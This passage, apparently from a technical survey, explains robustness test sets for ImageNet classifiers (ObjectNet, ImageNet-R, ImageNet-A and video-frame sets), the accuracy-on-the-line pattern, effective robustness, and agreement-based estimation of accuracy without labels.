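While drawing the boxes, Borji also noticed wrong labels, including ones for a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Some objects were almost hidden by the hand holding them, or identifiable only by the text on their packaging. Some classes were easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. Borji gives examples of these problems but no count, so their share of the loss is unknown. They are unlikely to explain most of it, because the seven annotators could hardly have agreed with the labels 95% of the time if wrong labels were common enough to cause a 40-point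 loss. Taori and colleagues acknowledged the possible label problems but kept ObjectNet in their comparison because a substantial loss remained after Borji's corrections.

### Drawings, toys and other renditions

ImageNet's original instructions told annotators to accept photographs only, with no paintings or drawings. Two test sets consist largely of what that rule excluded.

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced *ImageNet-Sketch*, a test set meant to have 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The paper collected them by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, keeping only black-and-white results, and removing unsuitable pictures by hand. Where fewer than 50 were left, it added flipped and rotated copies, so the set contains fewer than 50,000 independent drawings.

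AlexNet classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly, about 44 points below its usual ImageNet accuracy. The sketches cover all 1,000 classes, so no adjustment for classes is necessary. A separately trained AlexNet in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) scored 10.3%, so the result doesn't depend on one training run. Some mistakes suggest that the network relied on small patches of an image. It misclassified an Afghan hound as a mop, probably because the fur resembled one, and a stethoscope as a hook.

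*ImageNet-R* has 30,000 images, mostly from Flickr searches that combined a class name with a word such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" or "toy". Crowd workers selected the pictures that showed the right object, and graduate students checked the labels again. The set also includes the drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, after Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, all-black images and a "pirate ship" class that the sketch team had collected incorrectly.

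| Model | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about ten times more labeled images | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, also trained on heavily distorted copies of images | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained against tiny malicious edits to images | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |

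The model in the last row has the smallest gap but is the least accurate on both sets. The row above it shows a real improvement, with accuracy more than ten points higher on renditions and only slightly lower on photographs.

Extra pretraining data made little difference in the table, perhaps because it came from the larger ImageNet collection, which also excludes renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures could help, but Instagram contains renditions such as cartoons and paintings. The ImageNet-R score of a model trained on those pictures therefore doesn't measure how well it handles a new kind of image, as ResNet-50's score does.

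The evidence that people can handle such images comes from older experiments in which they recognized scenes as quickly and accurately from line drawings as from photographs.

### ImageNet-A and adversarial filtering

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of pictures chosen because a network had got them wrong, a method known as adversarial filtering. The team began with user-labeled pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each picture. The team discarded a picture if either version got any crop right, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed at most 15 pictures of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx. Finally, graduate students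 picked clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

Few images passed the filter. Of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures the team downloaded, the networks misclassified 8,925, and 1,452 of those remained after the limit on repeated confusions. The students chose 80 of them. The whole set has 7,500 images.

ResNet-50 scores near zero on these pictures because of how the team selected them. Suppose a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 new photographs from its own training distribution. If you keep only the 100 failures, its accuracy falls from 90% to 0%, even though the kind of photograph hasn't changed. The filter causes the whole 90-point drop, so the drop doesn't estimate how much accuracy the network would lose on photographs from a typical new source.

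A second network's score on the set depends on how far it shares the mistakes of the network used to filter the pictures. In the same example, a second network that is also 90% accurate, but whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, will get about 90 of the 100 pictures right. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it will get none right.

Networks from 2019 and 2020 failed on most of the same images. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. A ResNet-50 pretrained on roughly ten times more labeled images reached 11.4%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer whose design is quite different from ResNet's, reached 28.2%.

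Many of the errors seem to come from spurious correlations. The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds. In a video of an alligator swimming, their predictions switched between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" estimates that the team's graduate students correctly classified about 90% of ImageNet-A. This confirms that most of the pictures are recognizable, but it isn't a fair measure of how far people outperform networks, because the pictures had been selected by students for being clear to people and by a filter for confusing a network.

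ImageNet-A can also mislead as a measure of progress. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5% for 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Such rapid gains show that a model has overcome ResNet-50's particular mistakes, and they shouldn't be expected on unfiltered images.

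### Neighboring video frames

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, studied much smaller changes. They took one random frame, called the anchor, from each of several thousand videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Four annotators compared the neighbors with the anchor and discarded any that differed noticeably in motion, background or blur. This left 57,897 images in 3,139 groups, with the images in each group looking nearly identical to a person.

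The groups form two test sets, named after the video collections they came from. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 30 broad classes, which cover 293 ImageNet classes, and YTBB-Robust has 22, which cover 229. For example, any breed of dog counts as "dog". The YouTube labels were often incomplete, and the annotators corrected them for 834 of the 2,030 anchors in YTBB-Robust.

These sets can measure two losses. The first is the usual drop in accuracy from ImageNet photographs to anchor frames. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, classified 67.5% of the anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust correctly. Most networks plotted by Taori and colleagues scored above 93% on ImageNet photographs of the matching classes, which suggests a loss of 25 points or more. ResNet-50 scored 57.0% on the YTBB-Robust anchors, but those categories match ImageNet's less well, so some of that loss may come from the labels.

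The second loss concerns consistency. A group counts as correct only if the network is right on every frame in it. For N groups, where group i has frames S_i and label y_i, the score is

worst-frame accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min_{b ∈ S_i} 1[f(b) = y_i],

where 1[·] is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. By this measure, ResNet-50 fell from 67.5% to 52.5% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 57.0% to 43.8% on YTBB-Robust.

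A 15-point drop here doesn't mean that the neighboring frames are 15 points harder, because a network must be right on all 21 frames of a group. A network that was right on 99% of frames, with errors scattered at random, would manage that only 81% of the time. Earlier work with a less strict measure found a loss of about 3% for the best networks. The worst-frame figure is still useful for a system that must be right on every frame, such as a self-driving car.

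The annotators' review makes it unlikely that large changes between frames explain the drop. For a ResNet-152 trained further on video frames, the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was about 16 points before the review and 14 after it.

### What a score on each set can mean

| Test set | What changes | How its makers chose images | What a score can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Room, camera angle and rotation of household objects | Workers photographed objects at home, following random instructions | Accuracy on unposed-looking home photographs, including the ability to pick out the right object |
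| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings replace photographs | Image search, then cleaning by hand, with some flipped or rotated copies | Recognition without color and with little texture |
| ImageNet-R | Style and material | Searches for renditions, then two rounds of human checks | Accuracy on art and toys, which are a new kind of image only for models that never trained on them |
| ImageNet-A | Pictures that mislead ResNet-50 | Adversarial filtering, then selection by hand | How many of ResNet-50's mistakes a model avoids, not its typical loss on new data |
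| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | Video frames replace photographs | One random frame per video, with reviewed labels | Ordinary accuracy on video frames, over broad classes |
| The same two sets, worst frame | Barely visible changes within 0.3 seconds | Neighboring frames that annotators judged similar | Consistency across a group of frames, not accuracy on a typical one |

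## Why accuracy on new data follows accuracy on the original data: the fitted line and effective robustness

The amount of accuracy that networks lose varies widely between new test sets, but on any single test set, a network's accuracy on the original data often closely predicts its accuracy on the new data. Recht and colleagues found this on their rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the two accuracies, plotted for each network, fell close to a straight line. Miller and colleagues then compared more than 3,000 trained models to find out how common such lines are, and named the pattern "accuracy on the line."

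### Fitting the line

For each pair of distributions, Miller and colleagues followed three steps:

1. Train many models on samples from the first distribution, with different architectures, settings, random seeds and amounts of data.
2. Test every model on held-out data from the first distribution and on data from the second.
3. Plot each model as a point, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, and look for a trend.

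The models ranged from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests, which are older methods without neural networks, to convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Both axes use the probit scale. It places an accuracy p at Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% therefore sits at 0, 84.1% at 1 and 97.7% at 2. The fitted line is

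Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(f)) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(f)) + b,

with slope a and offset b. If a is 1 and b is 0, models lose nothing under the shift.

The probit scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is about 11 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. This suits accuracy because the first step halves the number of errors, while the second removes only a fiftieth of them.

### How well the line fits

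R² measures how closely the points follow the line. It is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts accuracy on the new data no better than the average across all the models does.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
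| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 456 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, 2002–2013 | FMoW, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | iWildCam, new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | iWildCam, new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

CINIC-10 and STL-10 are separate benchmarks with labels compatible with CIFAR-10's. FMoW and iWildCam are the satellite and camera-trap tasks from WILDS. The FMoW score is accuracy in the model's worst world region, so its fitted line reflects a change in both time period and region.

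A high R² means that the accuracy loss is predictable, but the loss can still be large. Networks typically lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, even though the fit is almost perfect.

The camera-trap results are less regular. Pretrained models and models trained from scratch follow different lines, so fitting a single line to all of them would be misleading. Among the models trained from scratch, in-distribution accuracy accounts for only about half of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. Some other shifts, including one between hospitals, show no clear line.

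Even when R² is above 0.99, individual models can miss the fitted line by a percentage point. The plots range from weak classical methods to the best networks of the time, and over such a range a miss of that size barely lowers R². It can still reverse the order of two networks with nearly equal scores, as happened when PNASNet dropped from first to third place on ImageNetV2. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts such as those from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 or from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, every model produced by standard training on ID data alone has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the fitted curve.

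### What moves a model along the line

Many choices that change a model's accuracy leave it on the same line. Miller and colleagues tested three kinds of change in detail on the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2. They varied the settings for model size, regularization (methods that discourage a model from fitting noise) and the training algorithm. They also scored networks after every pass through the training data, and trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In each case the models stayed close to the original line, with an R² of 0.99.

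A strong network stopped halfway through training therefore has about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained weaker network with the same ID accuracy. The same is true of a good architecture trained on little data and a poor one trained on plenty. Classical methods such as nearest neighbors also lie on the line for several shifts, so the pattern isn't specific to neural networks. Miller and colleagues repeated the three experiments on CINIC-10, FMoW and two synthetic shifts and got the same result.

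More data from the original distribution improves out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but only by as much as the gain from higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy implies. Data from other sources can change the relationship between the two. Pretraining on ImageNet left models on the usual line relating ID to OOD accuracy for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, but put them on a different line for camera-trap images.

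If models fall close to the fitted line for a shift, a developer can choose the one with the highest ID accuracy, because it is probably also the best or nearly the best on the new data. A developer who has seen such a line for one shift can reasonably expect one for similar shifts, since CIFAR-10 models follow a line on four different natural test sets.

### Why raw percentages mislead

Recht and colleagues first summarized their ImageNet results in ordinary percentages, as new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. This formula works well for the networks they tested but fails at very low and very high accuracies. A model with 18% accuracy on ImageNet would get slightly less than 0% on ImageNetV2. A model with a perfect score on ImageNet would get 90.8%, so under this formula no model could close the gap. The CIFAR-10 formula has the same flaw, giving negative new accuracies for models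 below 43% on the original test set and 96.3% for a perfect model.

A line on the probit scale always predicts an accuracy between 0 and 1, because Φ only returns values in that range. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted such a line to a separate collection of 50 ImageNet models and found a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309. The table applies both formulas to four models that Recht and colleagues had tested. The weakest uses Fisher vectors, a technique that preceded deep networks.

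| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Forecast, raw percentages | Forecast, probit scale | Measured on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.3% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

The two formulas give nearly the same predictions for good networks. For the weakest model, the raw formula's prediction is more than five points too low and the probit formula's is one point too high, although the probit line was fitted to other models.

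The scale also affects what the slope seems to mean. In raw percentages, the slope for CIFAR-10.1 is 1.69, so the gap between original and new accuracy shrinks quickly as models improve. On the probit scale, Baek and colleagues found a slope of 0.842, so the gap widens slightly. Both slopes describe much the same pattern, because a given gap on the probit scale amounts to fewer percentage points near 100%.

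A probit slope below 1 could result from overfitting to the old test set, which would cause diminishing returns on the new one, or from the new images varying more in difficulty than the old ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a shift has a probit slope of 0.7 and no offset. (Miller and colleagues use the same slope in an idealized two-class simulation.) For a model with 90% ID accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.282. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of Φ(0.897) = 0.815. The other rows show the same calculation for two more accurate models on the same line.

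| ID accuracy | Φ⁻¹ of ID accuracy | Times 0.7 | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | OOD error ÷ ID error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.897 | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.85 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 3.090 | 2.163 | 98.5% | 1.4 | 15 |

All three models lie on one line, so their responses to the shift differ only in ways that follow from their ID accuracy. But the third model looks about six times as robust as the first if we measure robustness by the gap, and about one-eighth as robust if we measure it by the ratio of error rates.

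The trend in the gap therefore can't show whether larger models handle shift better. A developer could shrink the gap from 8.5 points to 1.4 just by adding training data from the original source. Users would benefit, because the OOD error rate would fall from 18.5% to 1.5%, but this wouldn't be evidence that a new method had made models less sensitive to shift.

### Effective and relative robustness

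Effective robustness separates lower sensitivity to shift from a general gain in accuracy. Taori and colleagues write acc₁(f) and acc₂(f) for a model's accuracies on the standard and shifted test sets, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy that ordinary models reach at a standard accuracy of x. Effective robustness is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

They estimate β only from standard models, which are trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special effort to make them robust. Their axes use the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which has nearly the same shape as the probit scale. A model on the line has ρ = 0. For example, ResNet-50 should score 64.1% by the probit line in the ImageNetV2 table but scores 63.3%, so its effective robustness is −0.8 points.

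Positive effective robustness (ρ) doesn't make a model useful. Miller and colleagues describe a way to raise ρ by replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses. On the probit line of Baek and colleagues for CIFAR-10.1 (slope 0.842, offset −0.216), a model with 93.5% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set should score 85.5% on CIFAR-10.1. If it guesses at random among the ten classes half the time, its two accuracies fall to 51.8% and 47.8%. On the same line, a model with 51.8% on the original test set should score only 42.9% on CIFAR-10.1, so the half-random model has an effective robustness of almost five points.

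Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure. If f′ is the model that results from applying some robustness method to a model f, its relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

For the half-random model, τ is about −38 points, which exposes the trick. A worthwhile method should make both ρ and τ positive.

The two measures also conflict for serious methods such as adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny malicious edits to its input. On the test sets of neighboring video frames, where a network must be right on every frame in a group, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But for ResNet-50 models, the average τ was −8.5 and −0.7, respectively. Although these networks were more consistent than others of equal accuracy, a user would have done better with ordinary training.

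### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues computed these measures for 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 trained with a method designed to improve robustness (such as adversarial training or special alterations of the training images), and 30 trained on much more data than the standard training set.

Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well on most of the natural test sets. R² was 1.00 (rounded) for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and for single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for single frames from YTBB-Robust, whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. For ImageNet-A, the fitted line had to bend at ResNet-50's accuracy.

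On these sets of ordinary photographs and video frames, most robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness. Among the nonstandard models, robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was only 0.24 for effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 for resistance to adversarial attacks. Robustness to a few individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, was a better predictor, but models trained on brightened images were not substantially more robust to the natural shifts.

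Training on more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. For ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues give these examples:

| Model | Additional training data | Effective robustness in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | A larger version of ImageNet with 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt models | One billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
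| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images collected by Google | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

The amount of data evidently doesn't determine the benefit. Two models in the table used the same 300 million images, but only one rose above the line. They also differ in architecture and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison what made the difference. Even the models above the line recovered little of the loss. EfficientNet-L2, for example, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 the line implied.

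Results differed on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other depictions. Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points for models trained on more data, though this may partly reflect renditions in their training data. Some methods that used no additional data also helped. Training on heavily distorted copies of images gave 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network with a modified architecture passed both tests, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Robustness methods therefore generally fail on new photographs of familiar objects, but not on every natural shift.

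Other researchers train models on several domains at once, using algorithms meant to make them work on an unseen domain. Taori and colleagues did not include such models in their collection. They point out that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of these algorithms in 2020 and found that standard training did as well or better.

### Objections to the baseline

Peer reviewers of the paper by Taori and colleagues raised three objections that still apply to studies of this kind. The first concerns the shape of β, the fitted curve. A straight line on logit axes fits most of the test sets, but ImageNet-A needed a bend, and a future dataset might need some other curve. A poorly fitting curve would make some models look more robust than they are. Another reviewer agreed but thought a bad fit could be informative, since the bend had shown how the choice of images affected ImageNet-A.

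The second objection is that relative robustness requires an unmodified model f for comparison. The choice of f is clear when a method changes only the training procedure. But a new architecture may have no natural counterpart, and the choice of f can then determine the sign of τ.

The reviewer's third concern was about leading with ImageNetV2, because Engstrom and colleagues had just attributed most of the accuracy drop on it to selection bias. The reviewer became less sure on learning that people do equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but still preferred ObjectNet as the main example. However, selection bias matters less for effective robustness than for the accuracy drop. If ImageNetV2 is simply a harder test, it is harder for the standard models too, and β already includes that difficulty.

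Later studies have applied the same control to other models. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images, reports that larger networks lose less accuracy, but that size no longer helped once ID accuracy was held fixed. In one family of vision transformers, the remaining correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models. It takes scores on two new test sets, removes the part of each that in-domain performance explains, and then checks whether what remains is correlated.

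### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line requires correct labels for the new data, which are often what a developer lacks. Baek and colleagues found a way around this. They look at how often two models give the same answer, whether or not it is right:

Agr(h, h′) = the share of inputs x for which h(x) = h′(x).

Two networks agree on an input when they make the same prediction, so measuring agreement doesn't require labels. Across more than 20 benchmarks, Baek and colleagues found that when OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy along a line, OOD agreement between pairs of networks also follows ID agreement along a line, with almost the same slope and offset. They call this agreement-on-the-line. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either, so a developer can check whether accuracy follows a line without labeling the new data.

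Their simpler algorithm, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labeled ID data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the ID data and on the unlabeled new data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line through them.
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into that line to estimate its OOD accuracy.

Suppose two models make the same prediction on 80% of the original data and 70% of the new data, and another two do so on 90% and 81%. After a probit transform of these percentages, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.80 and an offset of −0.15. If accuracy follows the same line, a model with 95% accuracy on the original data should score about 87.9% on the new data.

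ALine-S puts every model exactly on the line, so it assigns all of them an effective robustness of zero. A second algorithm, ALine-D, also uses the agreements that involve each particular model. Write z for a quantity on the probit scale and â for the fitted slope. For each pair,

½[z_OOD(h) + z_OOD(h′)] ≈ z(Agr_OOD) + â · (½[z_ID(h) + z_ID(h′)] − z(Agr_ID)).

The only unknowns in this equation are the two OOD accuracies on the left. Three or more models give enough such equations to solve for all the OOD accuracies by least squares.

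| Shift | R² of accuracy line | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Average error of ALine-D in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 2.1 |
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 1.3 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.411 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.263 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 5.5 |

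The error is largest where no tight line exists. Among the shifts with a tight line, it is largest on CIFAR-10.2, the only one of them where the two slopes differed significantly. ALine-D beat the older label-free methods on most shifts, though a method based on the model's own confidence did better on ImageNetV2, with an error of 1.1 points. Developers with only one model can use saved copies from different stages of its training, but the error is then larger, at 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

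Two models can agree on a wrong answer, so it isn't obvious why the method works. The agreement and accuracy lines also don't match for every kind of classifier. In experiments by Baek and colleagues, random forests and nearest-neighbor methods followed the accuracy line, but their agreement followed a different line. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) derives equal slopes for the two lines in a simplified mathematical setting, though their offsets can still differ.

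### Agreement among pretrained models

Most of the networks in the original study trained for a long time, so their errors could become different. Developers now usually start from one pretrained model and fine-tune it briefly, and the copies may make the same mistakes. If the copies agree almost as often on the new data while their accuracy drops, the method will miss most of the drop.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests this with CLIP and with language models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The copies of a model differed in one of three ways: the random starting values of the last layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of it used. Only different starting values reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, agreement stayed nearly as high on new data as on the original data. For CLIP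 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy with different starting values, 37.0% with reordered data and 35.9% with different subsets.

With a suitably varied set of models, ALine-D's estimates were off by 2.0% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and 8.4% on ImageNetV2. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, an 8.4% error is about five percentage points. The confidence-based method again did better on ImageNetV2, with an error of 3.0%. Agreement had its clearest advantage on question answering about unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Reddit posts, with an error of 3.6% against 19.1%. It failed on different checkpoints of one language model used zero-shot, where ID and OOD scores were only weakly related.

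Shared mistakes may become a greater problem as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar errors, even after correcting for the agreement that results from high accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%.

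None of these three studies tests agreement-on-the-line. It can still hold when models share errors, if shared errors are about as common on the original data as on the new data. When models share more of their errors after the shift, the estimates become too optimistic.

One response is to use a second model that was trained differently. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare a classifier's predictions with a blend of its own output and CLIP's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. Across natural and synthetic image shifts, their estimates missed the true error rate by 6.5 points on average, slightly less than the best earlier method they tested (6.7 points). They didn't compare their method with ALine. An error of that size may be acceptable for detecting that a classifier has failed badly on new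 data, but it is about three times the largest effective robustness in the ImageNetV2 examples of Taori and colleagues, so checking whether a model lies above the line still takes labeled data.

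## Why the line appears and where it fails

General theory doesn't predict that accuracies on two datasets will follow a line. Classical results only bound the gap by some distance d(D, D′) between the distributions:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′).

With a distance of 0.15, two models with the same 80% ID accuracy could score anywhere from 65% to 95% on the new data. Yet networks tested on ImageNetV2 stay within about a point of a single curve. To explain this, researchers have had to make further assumptions about the shift or the models, and stating those assumptions makes it easier to understand the cases where the line fails.

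### A shift in a random direction

Miller and colleagues derive the line for a simplified problem with two classes. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the original distribution D, each class forms a round cloud of points:

x | y ~ N(μ·y, σ²I).

The clouds have their centers at μ and −μ and the same spread σ in every direction. The shifted distribution D′ has the same form, but with

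μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α rescales the signal that separates the classes and γ rescales the noise. The centers also move by β in a random direction Δ.

A linear classifier θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy depends on how far the center of each cloud lies from the decision boundary, measured in units of the spread:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Putting μ′ and σ′ into the same formula gives

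Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ/‖θ‖)·Δ.

Without the last term, every classifier would lie exactly on a line with slope α/γ. The last term depends on the overlap between the classifier's direction and the direction of the shift. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d. Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into a guarantee. If Δ is independent of θ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

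|Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. The typical deviation from the line is 0.05 on the probit scale, so a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have an OOD accuracy of 81.5%, give or take 1.3 points. With 1,000 dimensions and the same other settings, the typical deviation would be 0.5, and the same classifier could easily score 65% or 92%. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests also followed the line in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

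A classifier trained only on D meets the independence condition, because its training data contain no information about Δ. Pretraining on other data may break the condition, since those data may resemble the new distribution. An adversary who chooses the shift after seeing the classifier deliberately breaks the condition.

The model is too simple to account for every feature of real lines. Its line has no offset, so a classifier that guesses at random scores 50% on both distributions. The probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 has an offset of −0.309.

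### Models that find the same images hard

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* describes another possible explanation, in which both test sets mix easy and hard images and the new set has more hard ones. If a classifier's accuracy on hard images is a linear function of its accuracy on easy ones, then its accuracy on the new set is a linear function of its accuracy on the original. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and it predicts a line in raw percentages, whereas the measured accuracies fall closer to a line on the probit scale.

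Recht and colleagues later replaced the two groups with a continuous scale. Suppose a model with skill s classifies an image of hardness h correctly with probability Φ(s − h), and hardness has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The model's accuracy is then Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v)). If the new images have mean m′ and variance v′, the accuracies follow a probit line with

slope = √((1 + v)/(1 + v′)) and offset = (m − m′)/√(1 + v′).

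Harder images lower the line, and more varied images flatten it. Miller and colleagues point out that it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in real images. The model also assumes that the same images are hard for every network.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) measured how much networks agree. For every pair among 66 ImageNet models, it counted the images that the less accurate model got right and the more accurate one got wrong. If a 70% model and an 80% model made independent errors, such images would make up 14% of the test set (0.7 × 0.2). The measured share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three-quarters of them. The more accurate model therefore gets right most of the images that the less accurate one does.

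To see why this produces a line, suppose models A, B and C have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and overlap perfectly. B gets everything right that A does, plus another 10% of the test set, and C gets all of that right, plus a further 10%. On new data, the accuracy gain from A to B is the share of images that B gets right and A doesn't, and the gain from B to C is the share that C gets right and B doesn't. If the shift multiplies both shares by the same factor, the three models lie exactly on a line. The line bends only if the shift changes one share much more than the other.

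Mania and Sra express this second requirement as a limit on the size of the shift. Let E be a pattern of right and wrong answers among three models, such as "A wrong, B and C right". If P(E) is its share of the original data and Q(E) its share of the new data, they require

(1 − δ₁)P(E) − ν₁ ≤ Q(E) ≤ (1 + δ₂)P(E) + ν₂

for every pattern in which the three models are not all right or all wrong. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, all 274,560 such patterns met this condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. In the example with perfect overlap, B must then score within 5.5 points of the line through A and C.

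Neither overlapping errors nor a limited shift is enough alone to keep models on the line. Mania and Sra construct three models with independent errors that miss the line by 16.3 points under a shift that meets the same limits. If the models' errors overlapped perfectly but the shift had no limit, the three models could score 50%, 90% and 90%.

This argument explains why accuracies don't scatter widely, but not why the lines are so tight. The guarantee of 5.5 points is loose compared with actual deviations of about one point, and it grows to 8.4 points if the overlap has 5% exceptions. For CIFAR-10.1, δ₂ has to be 1.7, which makes the guarantee poor, although the actual line is about as tight as the one for ImageNetV2. Mania and Sra also found that two straight segments in raw percentages fit the ImageNetV2 results almost as well as the probit line, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998. The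 good probit fit is therefore weak evidence that anything in the images follows a normal distribution. Mania and Sra leave open why networks make such similar errors.

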